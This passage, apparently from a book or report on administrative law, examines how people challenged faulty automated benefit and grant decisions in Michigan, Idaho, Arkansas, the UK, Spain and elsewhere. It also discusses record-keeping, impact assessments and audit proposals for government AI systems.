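In most of the reversed cases, the person had received too much but had not intended to cheat. MiDAS was therefore better at detecting overpayments than these percentages suggest, but someone whose honest mistake led to a $1,000 overpayment faced a bill of $5,000 before interest. The reversal rate was lower when investigators were involved, but still far too high for accusations of dishonesty.

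### Who had to answer for MiDAS

Patti Cahoo and others sued contractors and agency staff. In 2019, the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit let their main claim proceed because they alleged that MiDAS had stopped benefits and seized money without notice or a hearing. Under *Goldberg*, this was already clearly illegal, and using a computer did not change that.

Four years later, the same court ruled for the last two officials in the case. American officials are immune from damages unless they violated a right that earlier cases had clearly established. Only four individual plaintiffs remained. The state had not cut off ongoing benefits for any of them, and it had collected their debts months or years after the notices. They had 30 days to protest and several levels of appeal. Chief Judge Sutton found no earlier case showing that such a procedure was inadequate. The court called MiDAS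 "difficult to defend as a matter of policy" but did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional.

Batchelder would have let a jury hear the claims. Cahoo had discovered a debt of $34,475 on her credit report while preparing for bankruptcy, and another plaintiff learned of hers when the government intercepted her tax refund. By then, the time to appeal had expired for both of them. The majority answered that nobody had presented evidence linking the two supervisors to how the agency delivered its letters. When separate teams and contractors build a system, each person's role may be too small to make them liable for the whole system.

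The trial judge had also refused to allow a class action, partly because the court would have had to find out who had received the letters. As a result, a failure of notice that affected thousands of people had to be disputed case by case.

Suing the state itself worked better. Grant Bauserman protested online when the agency demanded $19,910, but it took his tax refund while the protest was pending. Three months later, it declared its findings void, and it later returned the money. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), a majority of the Michigan Supreme Court held that people can claim damages from the state for such violations of Michigan's constitution if no other adequate remedy exists. Two of the three dissenting judges thought only the legislature could create such a claim, while the third would have applied an older test and allowed no damages in this case. Bloomberg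 Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) reports that the vote was 4–3 and that about 40,000 workers could sue. The state agreed to settle for $20 million later that year.

Damages come late, however, and people can lose them by missing a deadline. One of Bauserman's fellow plaintiffs lost his claim because he had not acted within six months of first losing money.

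### Idaho's unexplained budgets

In Idaho, people could not tell from their letters why their support had fallen. Medicaid, the American public health programme for people on low incomes, pays for adults with developmental disabilities to live at home instead of in institutions, and each adult has an annual budget. In 2011, the state cut many of these budgets. According to Courthouse News, the benchmark fell from $54,965 to $24,476.

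An assessor recorded the person's needs on a form, and a program did a simple calculation, starting with a fixed sum and adding or subtracting an amount for each answer. One woman started with $24,476.75, lost $3,190.68 because of her age and gained $8,881.87 for her living situation. The ACLU of Idaho, a civil liberties group that represents the claimants, says on its page *K.W. v. Armstrong* that the state first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret.

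The federal appeals court upheld an order that blocked the state's cuts to people's budgets until they received proper notice. It rejected the state's argument that calculating a lower budget did not take anyone's property, as Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015) explains. The trial judge, Lynn Winmill, repeatedly rejected the state's notices. The ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults* quotes the judge's complaint that a notice said only that "several factors may have affected" a budget, without identifying which ones had changed that person's result.

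Winmill next ruled on the program itself, in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (US District Court for the District of Idaho, 2016). The department had collected 3,512 records to build the program but used only 733, because so many contained errors or gaps. Department staff estimated that the program gave between 10% and 15% of people too little. The department had never checked how many budgets were actually too low, and it had abolished a form of human review that used to raise 62% of the budgets reviewed. Winmill held that the program was unreliable enough to violate due process.

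Appeals could not make up for these faults. Officials would raise a budget only if someone's "health and safety" required it, but no rule defined the phrase. Officials also did not explain refusals. Many claimants could not read the notice or prepare a case alone. When lawyers asked a manager how the department made sure that people without family or a guardian could appeal, she answered, "I'm not aware that we do anything".

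Winmill applied the *Mathews* factors to a scoring booklet that assessors used. People could look at their answers in it, but could not copy them or use the booklet at a hearing. The publisher feared that it would lose sales and that people would learn which answers to give. But a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars, and an assessor who copied scores by hand could easily make a mistake that nobody could prove without the booklet. Winmill thought a confidentiality order and limiting access to the scoring pages would largely protect the publisher, and required the department to find a way for people to use those pages.

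The judge also ordered the department to define its standard, give reasons, test the program regularly and make sure each person had a competent helper before it confirmed a cut. The last requirement is unusual and sensible, since an explanation is of little use to someone who cannot read it. The earlier court order kept budgets at their previous level, which spared people from having to manage on the disputed amounts for years. The parties settled in 2016, but the department still had no fair replacement in 2024, when the court appointed an outside expert to speed up the work. The ACLU of Idaho reports that, in a dispute over a possible new tool, another judge found that it "defies logic" to keep the tool's manual from people throughout their appeals.

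### A change of method that nobody announced

In January 2016, Arkansas stopped relying on nurses to decide how many hours of home care each disabled person needed and began using a program that sorted people into groups with set hours. Disabled people challenged the adoption of the rule behind this change rather than its results. They said their hours had fallen by 43% on average, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. In 2017, the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting the claimants and did not require them to go through the agency's appeals first.

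American agencies must usually publish a proposed rule and invite comments before adopting it. In May 2018, a judge ruled that the Arkansas Department of Human Services had failed to describe the nature and significance of a new method in its notice, according to the department's summary of the ruling. The judge barred the department from using the method for anyone until the department had properly adopted it.

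A public notice might have exposed mistakes before they hurt anyone. The journalist Colin Lecher reported in 2018 that questioning during the lawsuit revealed that the software mishandled cerebral palsy. The error had produced wrong results for hundreds of people, mostly by reducing their hours. They could not have learned of it from their own letters.

The victory did not last. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018) reports that the agency proposed an emergency rule and won legislators' approval for it in the same week. The judge held the agency in contempt, but Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019) reports that the state's Supreme Court found the emergency rule lawful, although the rule used the same method. The agency later adopted a permanent new rule, and the judge lifted the ban. A challenge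 to rulemaking can therefore force an agency to explain a program publicly and delay it for everyone, but it does not guarantee that anyone will get their old hours back.

### Finding out that a system took part

People cannot ask how a program worked if the agency will not say whether it used one. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, gives tax relief to companies that carry out research. Thomas Elsbury, who advises such companies, saw letters from HMRC with American spellings and statements that did not fit the facts of the claims. In December 2023, he asked whether the team checking these claims used language models, and with what safeguards.

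HMRC replied that it held the information but would not release it, saying that disclosure would help people avoid tax. Eight months later, it decided it should have refused to say whether it held anything. The Information Commissioner, who enforces the UK's freedom of information law, accepted this. The First-tier Tribunal overturned the Commissioner's decision in *Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner* (2025). It found the supposed risk of fraud "unsubstantiated and unevidenced", according to Ropes & Gray, and thought the Commissioner had given too little weight to the benefits of openness.

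This was the right result for the question Elsbury asked. A dishonest company gains very little from knowing that a language model may have drafted its letter, and HMRC had already confirmed that it held relevant information. The company would gain much more from learning which features of a claim trigger an investigation. The tribunal's order allows for this difference, since HMRC had to say what it held but could still withhold the contents if it gave legal grounds. Ross Martin puts the deadline for complying at 18 September 2025.

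Spelling and punctuation errors are poor evidence of AI use, since officials make them too. An agency can easily remove the doubt by stating in each letter whether it used an AI system and what the system did. Canada's notice in Kémy Adé's case included this information, although the human check it described had failed.

### Source code and the Spanish energy discount

Spain gives poorer households a discount on their electricity bills. Power companies use government software called BOSCO to check whether an applicant qualifies. Configuration errors in the software wrongly excluded thousands of vulnerable people. Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, asked for the software's documents and source code in 2018. The transparency authority granted access to the technical specification and test results but refused the code.

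Two lower courts agreed with the refusal. According to the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), the Supreme Court ruling that overturned them, they reasoned that the government owned the copyright and that attackers might study the code for unrepaired weaknesses. Attackers could then reach connected databases, including tax records and information about victims of domestic violence. The appeal court also thought that people did not need the code to protect their rights, because they could still challenge the resulting decision in the ordinary way.

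Spain's Supreme Court weighed these interests and ordered the government to hand over the code. It also described access to public information as a constitutional right that people can enforce. As a narrower alternative, Civio had asked for only the part of the code that decides who qualifies, so that it could compare it with the law.

That alternative is a good model for other agencies. Agencies can usually separate the deciding rules from passwords and database connections, and security specialists generally advise against relying on secret code for protection. An old government system may still contain serious weaknesses, so an agency may need time to fix them before publication. The copyright argument is weaker because a public body has little commercial reason to protect a program that only it needs, and the kind of limited access Winmill proposed can protect a private vendor's interests.

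The risk of gaming also depends on what the code does. Spanish law already sets out who qualifies for the discount, so a cheat would learn nothing useful from BOSCO's code, and a household that changes its circumstances to meet the conditions is entitled to the discount. An agency has better grounds for withholding part of a fraud model, because someone who saw it could change an irrelevant detail to avoid a check.

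Source code reveals the most about a rules engine, because it contains the rules themselves. The code of a scoring model may reveal little, because the weights that determine who gets a high score are usually in a separate file. A reader also needs those weights, the threshold and the instructions for preparing the data. France's family benefits agency published both the code and the weights, so readers can see what raises a score, but not whether the data behind it were sound.

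A large language model has billions of weights, and nobody can read a policy from them. An agency that rents the model from a vendor may not have the weights at all. The agency's instructions to the model are often more informative. The question Justin Fox put to ChatGPT about American humanities grants revealed more about the grant decisions than ChatGPT's code could have. Outsiders can also learn a lot if the agency lets them submit invented cases and see which changes to a case alter the answer. Joshua Kroll and colleagues argued in 2017 that disclosing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a system is fair.

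Few claimants will read code or run such tests. Claimants benefit when a group like Civio does so and publishes its findings, but they still need the facts and reasons in their own cases.

### Who appeals and who wins

Wrong decisions can go unappealed, so a low number of appeals is weak evidence that an agency's decisions are right, though agencies often cite it. In Michigan, people appealed 4,955 of about 67,700 fraud findings, or roughly 7%, so counting successful appeals would have put the error rate at no more than about 7%. According to the Small Business Association of Michigan, the agency's later review reversed 43,928 findings that nobody had appealed, which is 65% of all the fraud findings.

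The success rate among people who do appeal can mislead in the other direction, because those with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. In *Mathews*, for example, claimants who took a refusal to a hearing won 58.6% of the time, but by another measure the overall reversal rate was 3.3%. The Supreme Court concluded that neither figure satisfactorily measured the procedure's fairness.

A similar gap exists in Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide public health cover to older Americans. The research organisation KFF found that in 2022, patients or their doctors appealed about 10% of refusals to approve treatment, and insurers fully or partly reversed 83% of the refusals they reconsidered. Nobody knows how many of the other refusals were wrong, but it would be surprising if almost all were right.

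Help affects whether people appeal and whether they win. In a British study published in 1989, Hazel and Yvette Genn found that skilled representation raised the chance of success in social security appeals from 30% to 48%. Many claimants in Idaho could not have started an appeal without help. People may also give up because they owe too little to justify the trouble or because they assume the computer must be right. An agency will receive few appeals if its errors fall mainly on people like these.

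An agency can find mistakes that appeals miss by reviewing a random sample of the decisions nobody challenged. Suppose 200 of an agency's 1,000 refusals are wrong, and only 20 people appeal, all of them wrongly refused. A caseworker who reviews 100 refusals chosen at random from the other 980 should find about 18 mistakes.

### Correcting every affected case

Individual appeals also fall short when one fault affects thousands of people, because each successful appeal corrects only that claimant's case and leaves the fault in place. The Australian government kept Robodebt running despite losing many such appeals. An agency can also settle the strongest cases and avoid a ruling that would apply to the rest.

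Computer records can make a wider correction practical. An agency that finds a fault in its income calculation can search for every case that used it, recalculate the results and pay what it owes without waiting for applications. This is fairest to people who never received the letter or had no one to help them. If the correct answer depends on missing facts, such as wages in a particular week, the agency has to contact people or obtain their employers' records, and it should stop collecting the money meanwhile.

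Michigan's experience shows that this kind of review is possible even when the question is whether someone meant to cheat. The state's review produced more than $20.8 million in refunds, but it came two years after the automatic findings ended. By then, some of the people affected had gone bankrupt.

Reopening old cases is expensive and unsettles decisions that people and agencies have relied on. These are fair reasons to set a time limit for minor errors and not to demand repayment from people who gained from the same fault, but weak reasons for an agency to keep money it took because of a fault in its own program. Britain has reopened old cases over errors that had nothing to do with computers. In 2018, the government announced a review of about 1.6 million Personal Independence Payment (PIP) claims after the High Court struck down a rule that limited points for people whose psychological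 distress made journeys difficult.

Claimants need individual appeals as well, because a search for one known fault will miss other errors, such as an assessor's misunderstanding or a wrongly copied score. Agencies should treat a successful appeal as a possible sign of a wider fault and assign someone to check whether other cases share it.

### Designing decisions that people can challenge

In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue for an individual right to challenge significant automated decisions in the United States. They compare existing rights by whether the law sets precise rules or a general standard, and whether it mainly creates a procedure or also specifies when the person should win. The GDPR's right to contest a decision is a broad procedural standard that leaves organisations to work out most of the details.

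American law on credit card bills is much more precise. If a cardholder disputes a charge in writing within 60 days, the bank must acknowledge the dispute within 30 days and answer it within two billing cycles, up to a maximum of 90 days. The bank cannot collect the disputed amount in the meantime. Bauserman would have kept his tax refund under such a rule. Precise rules are easier to build into software and to enforce, but they can lead to automatic replies that meet the deadline without anyone considering the complaint. A benefits agency therefore needs fixed deadlines, a pause on collection and a duty to respond to what the person said.

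*Contestable AI by Design* (2022), by Kars Alfrink and colleagues, approaches the problem from the designer's side. Drawing on earlier research, they recommend five features:

- safeguards against harmful behaviour
- ways for people to influence a decision while the system is making it
- explanations
- a way to request human review
- tools that let outsiders examine the system

They also recommend practices such as involving affected people in development and monitoring the system after launch. In Michigan, it would have been especially useful for MiDAS to show people the weekly wages it had assumed and let them correct the figures before it reached a finding. This could have prevented many false accusations.

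Gilad Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, describes the aim of an appeal as a "credible second look", with an impartial reviewer and a remedy that can correct the rules as well as the outcome. Abiri is concerned with whether the public accepts a system's authority, which people may reject even when the system is accurate. But people may also accept a polite procedure that rarely corrects anything, so an agency should measure how often appeals lead to corrections separately from how satisfied people are with the process.

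Tests with users have mostly measured perceptions. In an experiment with 267 people, Mireia Yurrita and colleagues (2023) varied whether an imagined loan decision came with an explanation, human oversight and a chance to appeal. Participants felt better informed when they got an explanation and considered the procedure fairer when they could appeal. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight alone made a difference. Some participants found the explanations overwhelming. The experiment did not test whether participants could win a real appeal.

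Alfrink and colleagues tested their ideas in 2023 with a film about an imagined camera car that gathers data for a city and lets residents challenge its use. They showed it to 17 civil servants who worked with AI in a large European city. The officials doubted that the residents who took part would represent everyone else, and thought cities would need more staff and skills to respond to objections. These warnings are useful, but the interviews could not show whether residents would use the system.

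An agency could run a more informative trial by randomly sending some people its usual refusal letter and others a version with the key facts, a short correction form and the offer of a helper. Independent caseworkers would then decide a sample of cases from both groups afresh, including those of people who never replied. The better letter is the one with which a larger share of wrongly refused people get their money.

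## Records and assessments that let others check a system

An independent caseworker can decide an old claim afresh only if the agency has kept the evidence. If a system took part in the original decision, the caseworker also needs its inputs and outputs. An agency should not rely on staff to remember these, since the officer in *Pintarich* could not explain how a sentence had got into his own letter. The system has to save them automatically at the time.

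### What an agency needs to keep

| What to keep | What a reviewer can learn from it | Case where it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| The input data as they stood that day | Whether the facts were right | The yearly incomes that Robodebt spread over fortnights |
| The program or model, its version and its settings | Whether the same facts still give the same result | Universal Credit awards made before the rule on double wages changed |
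| The prompt or coded rule | Which criterion the system applied | The question about DEI that Justin Fox put to ChatGPT |
| The output before anyone edited it | Whether the system invented a fact | The robot panels in Kémy Adé's refusal letter |
| What the official saw, for how long, and what they changed | Whether a person really considered the case | The asylum summaries that caseworkers may read instead of transcripts |
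| Test results from before launch and since | Whether the agency knew of a fault | Idaho's estimate that 10% to 15% of budgets were too low |

With the first three items, an agency can usually rerun a rules engine or a scoring model and get the original result. A language model may produce a different output when rerun, and the vendor may have withdrawn the version the agency used, so the agency has to save the output itself. Limited storage is a weak reason not to, since a million decisions at 200 kilobytes of text each take up 200 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

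Privacy is a better reason to limit record-keeping, because these files contain medical reports and bank statements, and data protection law limits how long an agency may hold them. A sensible minimum retention period is the time in which someone can still challenge the decision, which can be long. The Australian government demanded money from Deanna Amato six years after paying her.

Detailed logs can also lead staff to leave their real reasons unrecorded. Staff at the Danish job centre kept their informal judgements about clients out of the permanent file, and caseworkers who know that software records every click may make more of their decisions by phone. An agency should therefore collect what it needs to check a decision and avoid using the log as a general measure of staff performance.

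### The 27 documents

American courts judge an agency on its record, and they normally presume that the record the agency certifies is complete. The record was incomplete in the humanities grants case, which the government lost in May 2026. McMahon recounts in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* that the government first produced 27 documents to explain more than 1,400 cancellations. The documents, all from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), did not show how the grants were selected or who applied the criteria, and they did not reveal the use of keyword searches or ChatGPT.

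On 18 December 2025, the judge ruled that this was not the whole record, which must include everything the decision-makers "directly or indirectly considered". According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the missing material included both a shared spreadsheet that several agencies could edit and attachments to the emails in which officials approved the final list. Law & Crime's *'Not optional or negotiable'* reports that she refused to accept a record "whose completeness or candor is in genuine doubt".

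Four days later, McMahon (2025), in *The Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, ordered the government to search the files of every executive agency that had played any role, including text messages on any application. The order also required four officials to give evidence before the end of January. About 3,700 more documents followed, and these were the first to describe the keyword searches and the use of ChatGPT, nine months after the cancellations.

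The government still tried to withhold some material, partly under the deliberative process privilege, which protects frank discussion among officials before a decision. McMahon (2026), in *The Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (NEH), held that the privilege does not apply when the lawsuit is about why the government acted. This could matter for prompts and draft outputs, which an agency might easily describe as part of its deliberations. The government also claimed that some emails were confidential legal advice, but the lawyers worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) and had no authority to act for NEH. McMahon ordered the release of all 96 documents still in dispute. In one, NEH's leaders acknowledged to DOGE that certain grants had received no individual analysis.

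People challenging a benefit decision may find it harder to get such evidence. The grant holders had a free speech claim, and the judge had told the government in September that such a claim justified a wider search for evidence. Someone with only an ordinary claim under the Administrative Procedure Act usually has to give the court a reason to think that documents are missing, which is difficult if neither the record nor the decision letter mentions AI.

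In June 2025, another federal judge had already granted a request to add material on "AI Use" to the administrative record in a challenge to cancelled health research grants (Young, 2025, *Order on Motion to Complete the Administrative Record*). He refused to add metadata, the hidden information about who created a file and when, but left the plaintiffs free to seek it for their other claims. The order is only a few lines long and gives almost no reasons, so it offers other courts little guidance. Excluding metadata could be an obstacle in some cases, since metadata may be the only evidence of how long an official had a file open.

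### Deleted notes and corrected software

Canada's immigration department routinely deletes material that its Chinook software generates. In *Mehrara* (2024), the Federal Court decided it could review a study permit refusal without that material, because the mistake was visible from the application and the officer's reasons. According to Karas and Asadi, the judge still warned that systematic deletion might not be the best practice, particularly where the software had shown risk indicators.

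The warning deserves more weight than its cautious wording suggests. If an officer bases a refusal on a risk indicator but writes careful reasons about something else, the deleted notes are the only proof of the actual reason. Keeping them until the time for a challenge has passed would take little effort.

A New Zealand case raised the question of whether a court can review a system's output at all. Software at the Ministry of Justice produces reports of people's criminal convictions from the courts' case management system. It mixed up conviction dates and sentence dates, and so misstated how many convictions a man named Yorston had. He complained that people had relied on the report in later court proceedings and when he applied for jobs and contracts. The High Court thought the ministry was not exercising public power when it produced the report, because the process was "essentially mechanical".

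In *Yorston v Attorney-General* (2026), the Court of Appeal disagreed. The ministry had adopted the system and ran it, and police and judges used its data every day, including for sentencing. Simpson Grierson's *Automation under review* explains that the court saw producing the reports as an exercise of executive power that "must be amenable to" review. The New Zealand approach requires only that a public body put the system to use, whereas the majority in *Pintarich* made the existence of a decision depend on what an official had thought.

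*Yorston* is still a fairly weak precedent. The ministry had corrected the report by the time of the appeal, so the judges did not need to settle the point and left it open. The software also did not involve AI. The law firm expects later challenges to focus on how agencies design, test and correct their systems, which is plausible but untested.

The ministry corrected Yorston's report by removing the column of conviction dates. That prevents the column from misleading anyone again, but someone harmed by an earlier report needs a copy of what the employer or judge saw, which is another reason to keep old versions.

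### What a challenger has to prove

English judicial review gives claimants few tools for examining software. Judges rarely hear witnesses, admit expert evidence or order an agency to hand over documents, because most cases concern law rather than disputed facts. Judges rely instead on the agency's duty of candour, which requires it to explain the relevant facts fully, even those that damage its case.

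Sales thinks judicial review procedure will have to change for automated decisions. Courts already accept that expert evidence may be relevant when a claimant alleges a serious technical error in the reasoning behind a decision, and he expects many challenges to software to allege such errors. Design documents and staff training manuals will also become more important. But claimants must normally apply within three months, and in that time they may have to find out how a system works, pay an expert and persuade a judge that they have an arguable case. Sales would therefore have the duty of candour apply before a claim begins and have courts extend the deadline more readily.

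He also asks whether a challenger will have to prove that a whole system is flawed, which would give agencies extra protection. The answer ought to depend on what the claimant wants. If she wants the court to set aside a refusal in her own case, she should only have to show that a fault affected that decision. If she wants the court to stop the agency from using the system, she will need evidence about many other cases, and English judges are reluctant to weigh such statistics.

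Many claimants will fall between these positions, with a fault in their own case that looks likely to recur. Sales's proposal to make the agency explain its system would help them. The proposal has precedents in other disputes, where courts may draw conclusions against a party that chose not to call a witness who could have explained something. The Hague District Court did something similar when it counted the Dutch government's secrecy about its fraud model against the government.

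A claimant can also challenge how an agency prepared to use a system. English law requires a decision-maker to take reasonable steps to inform itself, and Sales thinks this could include examining the risk of bias in a system before choosing it. The Court of Appeal reached a similar result under equality law in *Bridges* (2020), which concerned live facial recognition by South Wales Police. The force had never checked whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities, and the manufacturer would not disclose its training data. The court accepted that the manufacturer might have commercial reasons for this but held that they did not excuse the force from its own duty. The claimant did not have to prove that the software was biased, because the force's failure to investigate was enough to breach that duty.

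If a court finds a system unlawful, thousands of earlier decisions may share the fault. Sales expects judges to look for orders that do justice to the claimant without making the agency scrap a generally effective system. A court could give the agency time to repair the system and correct the affected cases, but this works only if the agency's records show which version decided each case and on what data.

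### Assessments before a system goes live

These cases all began after someone had suffered a loss. Several governments now also require agencies to examine a system before using it, which turns general legal duties into tasks that officials can complete and outsiders can check.

| Legal duty | Canada's directive | EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | US memo M-25-21 (high-impact uses) |
|---|---|---|---|
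| A person with authority decides | A human makes the final decision at the two highest impact levels | Trained staff must be able to override the output | Human oversight suited to the risk |
| The facts are sound and relevant | Tests of the data for unintended bias | Standards for the quality of training and test data | Testing before use that reflects real conditions |
| The person can challenge the result | An explanation and information about ways to appeal | An explanation, and complaints to a regulator | Human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate |

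Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, has the most precise scheme for assessing a system's impact. An agency answers a questionnaire about matters such as who the decisions affect, how easily it can reverse them and what data the system uses. The answers produce a score, and its percentage of the maximum determines the system's impact level.

| Score | Level | Expected impact |
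|---|---|---|
| 0–25% | I | Little or none, and brief |
| 26–50% | II | Moderate and probably reversible |
| 51–75% | III | High and difficult to reverse |
| 76–100% | IV | Very high and irreversible |

The agency also gets points for precautions, such as consultation and testing. If it earns at least 80% of the points available, the system's impact score falls by 15%. Suppose a benefits system scores 55%, which puts it at level III. With enough precautions, the score becomes 55 × 0.85 = 46.75%, and the system drops to level II, where the directive no longer requires a human to make the final decision.

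That may be reasonable if the precautions work, but they do not make a wrongful refusal easier to reverse. The agency also fills in the questionnaire itself. The best protection is the requirement to publish the result, which lets critics dispute an implausible answer.

The EU AI Act regulates both the supplier and the public body. For a listed high-risk system, the supplier must manage risks, write technical documentation and build in automatic logging. The public body must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must describe who the system will affect, how it might harm them, who will oversee it and how people can complain. The body must also register its use of the system in an EU database, although the public cannot see the entries on asylum and migration.

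These duties start on 2 December 2027 for listed systems. The original Act required older systems in public authorities to comply by August 2030. Nobody can yet say whether the rules work, because few agencies have had to follow them.

The Act requires suppliers to keep technical documentation for ten years, but the public body has to keep the logs for only six months unless other law requires longer. A reviewer might therefore be able to read how engineers designed a system but have no record of what it did in the claimant's case. In the humanities grants case, the revealing documents emerged nine months after the decisions. An agency that kept logs for the minimum period would have deleted those logs by then.

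The definition of high risk also leaves some room for avoidance. A supplier can conclude that a listed system is not high-risk if the system only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment, unless it profiles people. The supplier of a tool that summarises asylum interviews would have an incentive to say it only prepares material for caseworkers. Whether the exception applies should depend on how much caseworkers rely on the summary, which the supplier may not know.

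In the United States, the White House budget office issued memo M-25-21 on 3 April 2025. It required agencies to test high-impact AI systems before use, assess their effects, monitor them and train the staff who operate them. The assessment had to cover the system's purpose, the quality of its data and its expected costs, and include an independent review. Agencies had a year to comply. After that, they had to stop using any high-impact system that did not meet these requirements, unless their chief AI officer granted a waiver.

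### Whether agencies comply

According to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026), US agencies classed 445 of the AI uses they reported for 2025, or about one in eight, as high-impact. The budget office last updated this inventory on 13 April 2026, ten days after the deadline for the safeguards. The count does not show that anyone tested the high-impact systems, and an agency has less work to do if it gives fewer systems that label.

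American agencies have often missed earlier deadlines or had them extended. Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho found in 2022 that about half of the agencies they thought should have published an AI inventory had not. When the previous administration's safeguards fell due in December 2024, agencies obtained extensions for most of the systems concerned. Some of the delay was probably innocent, since officials had to find the systems first and many lacked technical staff.

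An inventory can also miss the uses that matter most. Officials compile it from systems they know about, typically ones that somebody bought or built. They are unlikely to list a case in which an employee pastes 1,100 grant descriptions into a public chatbot over a few days.

Canadian federal agencies had published only around 20 assessments by 2024, when Joanna Redden and colleagues listed 303 automated tools that public bodies in Canada had used or considered. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because many of the tools belonged to provinces or police forces that the directive does not cover. But they suggest that even a precise rule covers only a small part of governments' use of automated tools.

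Britain has a public register, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, in which departments describe each tool, its purpose, its data and the role of human staff. The government made it compulsory for central departments in February 2024, by policy rather than statute. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that the register had only 33 records in January 2025. Departments have added more since.

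A register entry, like a sentence in a decision letter, shows a claimant that there is a system to ask about, but it does not show whether the system works. The standard also covers only tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or interact directly with people, so a department can leave out a tool it considers minor.

In October 2025, Australia's information commissioner reviewed the websites of 23 federal agencies that have legal authority to automate decisions, to check what they disclose. Mondaq gives the results as percentages, which correspond to these numbers.

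| What the agency's published information contained | Agencies |
|---|---|
| A statement that it uses automated decision-making | 4 |
| A reference to it, without confirming its use | 9 |
| No mention | 10 |

None of the 23 agencies had published a policy or guidelines on when and how it automates decisions. All of them had published the general information that freedom of information law requires, but most left the public unable to tell whether a computer might decide their case. The review covered only websites, and some of the agencies that did not mention automation might not be using their power to automate.

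From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy law will require agencies and many businesses to state in their privacy policies when a program makes, or substantially shapes, decisions that significantly affect people. They must also describe the kinds of decisions and personal information involved. The government is also planning a general law on automated decisions, as the Robodebt Royal Commission recommended, and consulted on it in late 2024. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's findings on the aged-care tool support making the new rules enforceable.

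The clearest evidence on compulsory audits comes from private employers. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to publish a bias audit if they use certain automated tools to choose staff. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found 18 audits. They could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because an employer can decide that the law does not apply if it gives its managers enough discretion over the result. A rule for public agencies would have the same weakness if it covered only systems that "decide".

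### Caputo's dossier

Caputo wants to make this kind of documentation part of the record that American courts examine. At present, a person harmed by a decision usually cannot sue because an agency neglected a budget office memo. Under his proposal, an agency that relies on an AI system to decide cases or make rules would have to add a "Model and System Dossier" to the record. Its main contents would be:

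- the system's role, including whether staff use their freedom to disagree with it
- the sources and gaps in its data
- its measured performance, broken down by group and type of case
- attempts to make it fail, and what the agency did about the weaknesses
- a monitoring plan and a log of every change
- the officials responsible, and any limits that a vendor places on disclosure

A claimant could then argue that the testing was inadequate or that the agency had ignored a known fault. The amount of detail would depend on what was at stake, so a tool that sorts post would need very little.

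Under his second idea, an agency would only have to log ordinary retraining. If an update materially changed outcomes, the factors behind them or the way the system treats particular groups, the agency would have to revise the dossier, announce the change and explain its likely effects. Moving to a different kind of model might also trigger these duties. If the new version in effect applied a different rule, the agency would have to follow the full procedure for amending a rule, including public comment. The people in Arkansas whose home care was reduced would have had a claim of this kind even if the state had not changed the wording of its rule.

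For the threshold, agencies should count the changed decisions as well as compare the totals, because the award rate can stay the same even when many individual results change. If 90 old claims turn from awards into refusals and 90 others turn from refusals into awards, the rate does not change.

Caputo's third and most controversial idea is "deference to audit". Courts would presume that the technical side of an agency's decision was reasonable if the agency had completed the dossier, tested and monitored the system, and obtained independent confirmation that the system met set standards. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the audit had missed, but not by simply asserting that AI is untrustworthy. An agency that skipped the audit would face more sceptical review. Agencies would therefore have a practical reason to test their systems, and judges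 would be checking whether an official followed a required procedure, which they are used to doing.

### When paperwork replaces scrutiny

Caputo accepts that more procedure could make government slower without making it better. He cites a recent American air pollution standard, where changing one number took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page explanation. But he argues that the cost of auditing need not rise with the number of decisions. A $500,000 audit adds $5 to the cost of each decision if there are 100,000 decisions, and 50 cents if there are a million.

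This is persuasive for a stable system. But if a vendor makes four material changes a year, the agency may need four audits, which raises the cost per decision. Caputo concedes that his proposal fails if auditing costs grow as fast as the complexity of the systems, and he suggests trying it to find out whether they do.

A more serious danger is that a court defers to an audit of the wrong thing. Australia's health department carried out extensive trials of its aged-care tool, but they did not cover the final algorithm. A judge who checked only that the trials had taken place would have missed this. The audit standard therefore has to require the agency to test the version it uses, on the kind of cases that version handles, under current law.

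Even a proper audit can miss a rare group. If one claimant in 1,000 has motor neurone disease, a random sample of 2,000 cases will contain about two of them. The system could get every such case wrong and still be 99.9% accurate if it made no other errors. Caputo calls for results by group and type of case, but an agency can report results only for groups it has thought to include. Complaints and appeals often reveal groups that the designers overlooked, so a court should give less weight to an audit that ignored them.

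Deference should also apply only to the system, not to individual decisions made with it. An audit may show that a model is right in 95% of cases, which is relevant to whether the agency may use it, but not that the model was right about a particular claimant. If the presumption extended to individual decisions, people who were wrongly refused would have to argue against official statistics as well as the agency. Caputo limits the presumption to technical components, but agencies' lawyers would have strong reasons to test that limit.

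Caputo would have both teams inside agencies and outside bodies, such as the Government Accountability Office (GAO), audit AI systems. High-impact systems would also get a central review, possibly in the White House budget office. A central office could spot the same fault in several agencies. But DOGE, like the budget office, was part of the President's office, and an auditor who answers to the President would have struggled to stop DOGE's use of ChatGPT. GAO is more independent of the President because it works for Congress, though it would need many more technical staff.

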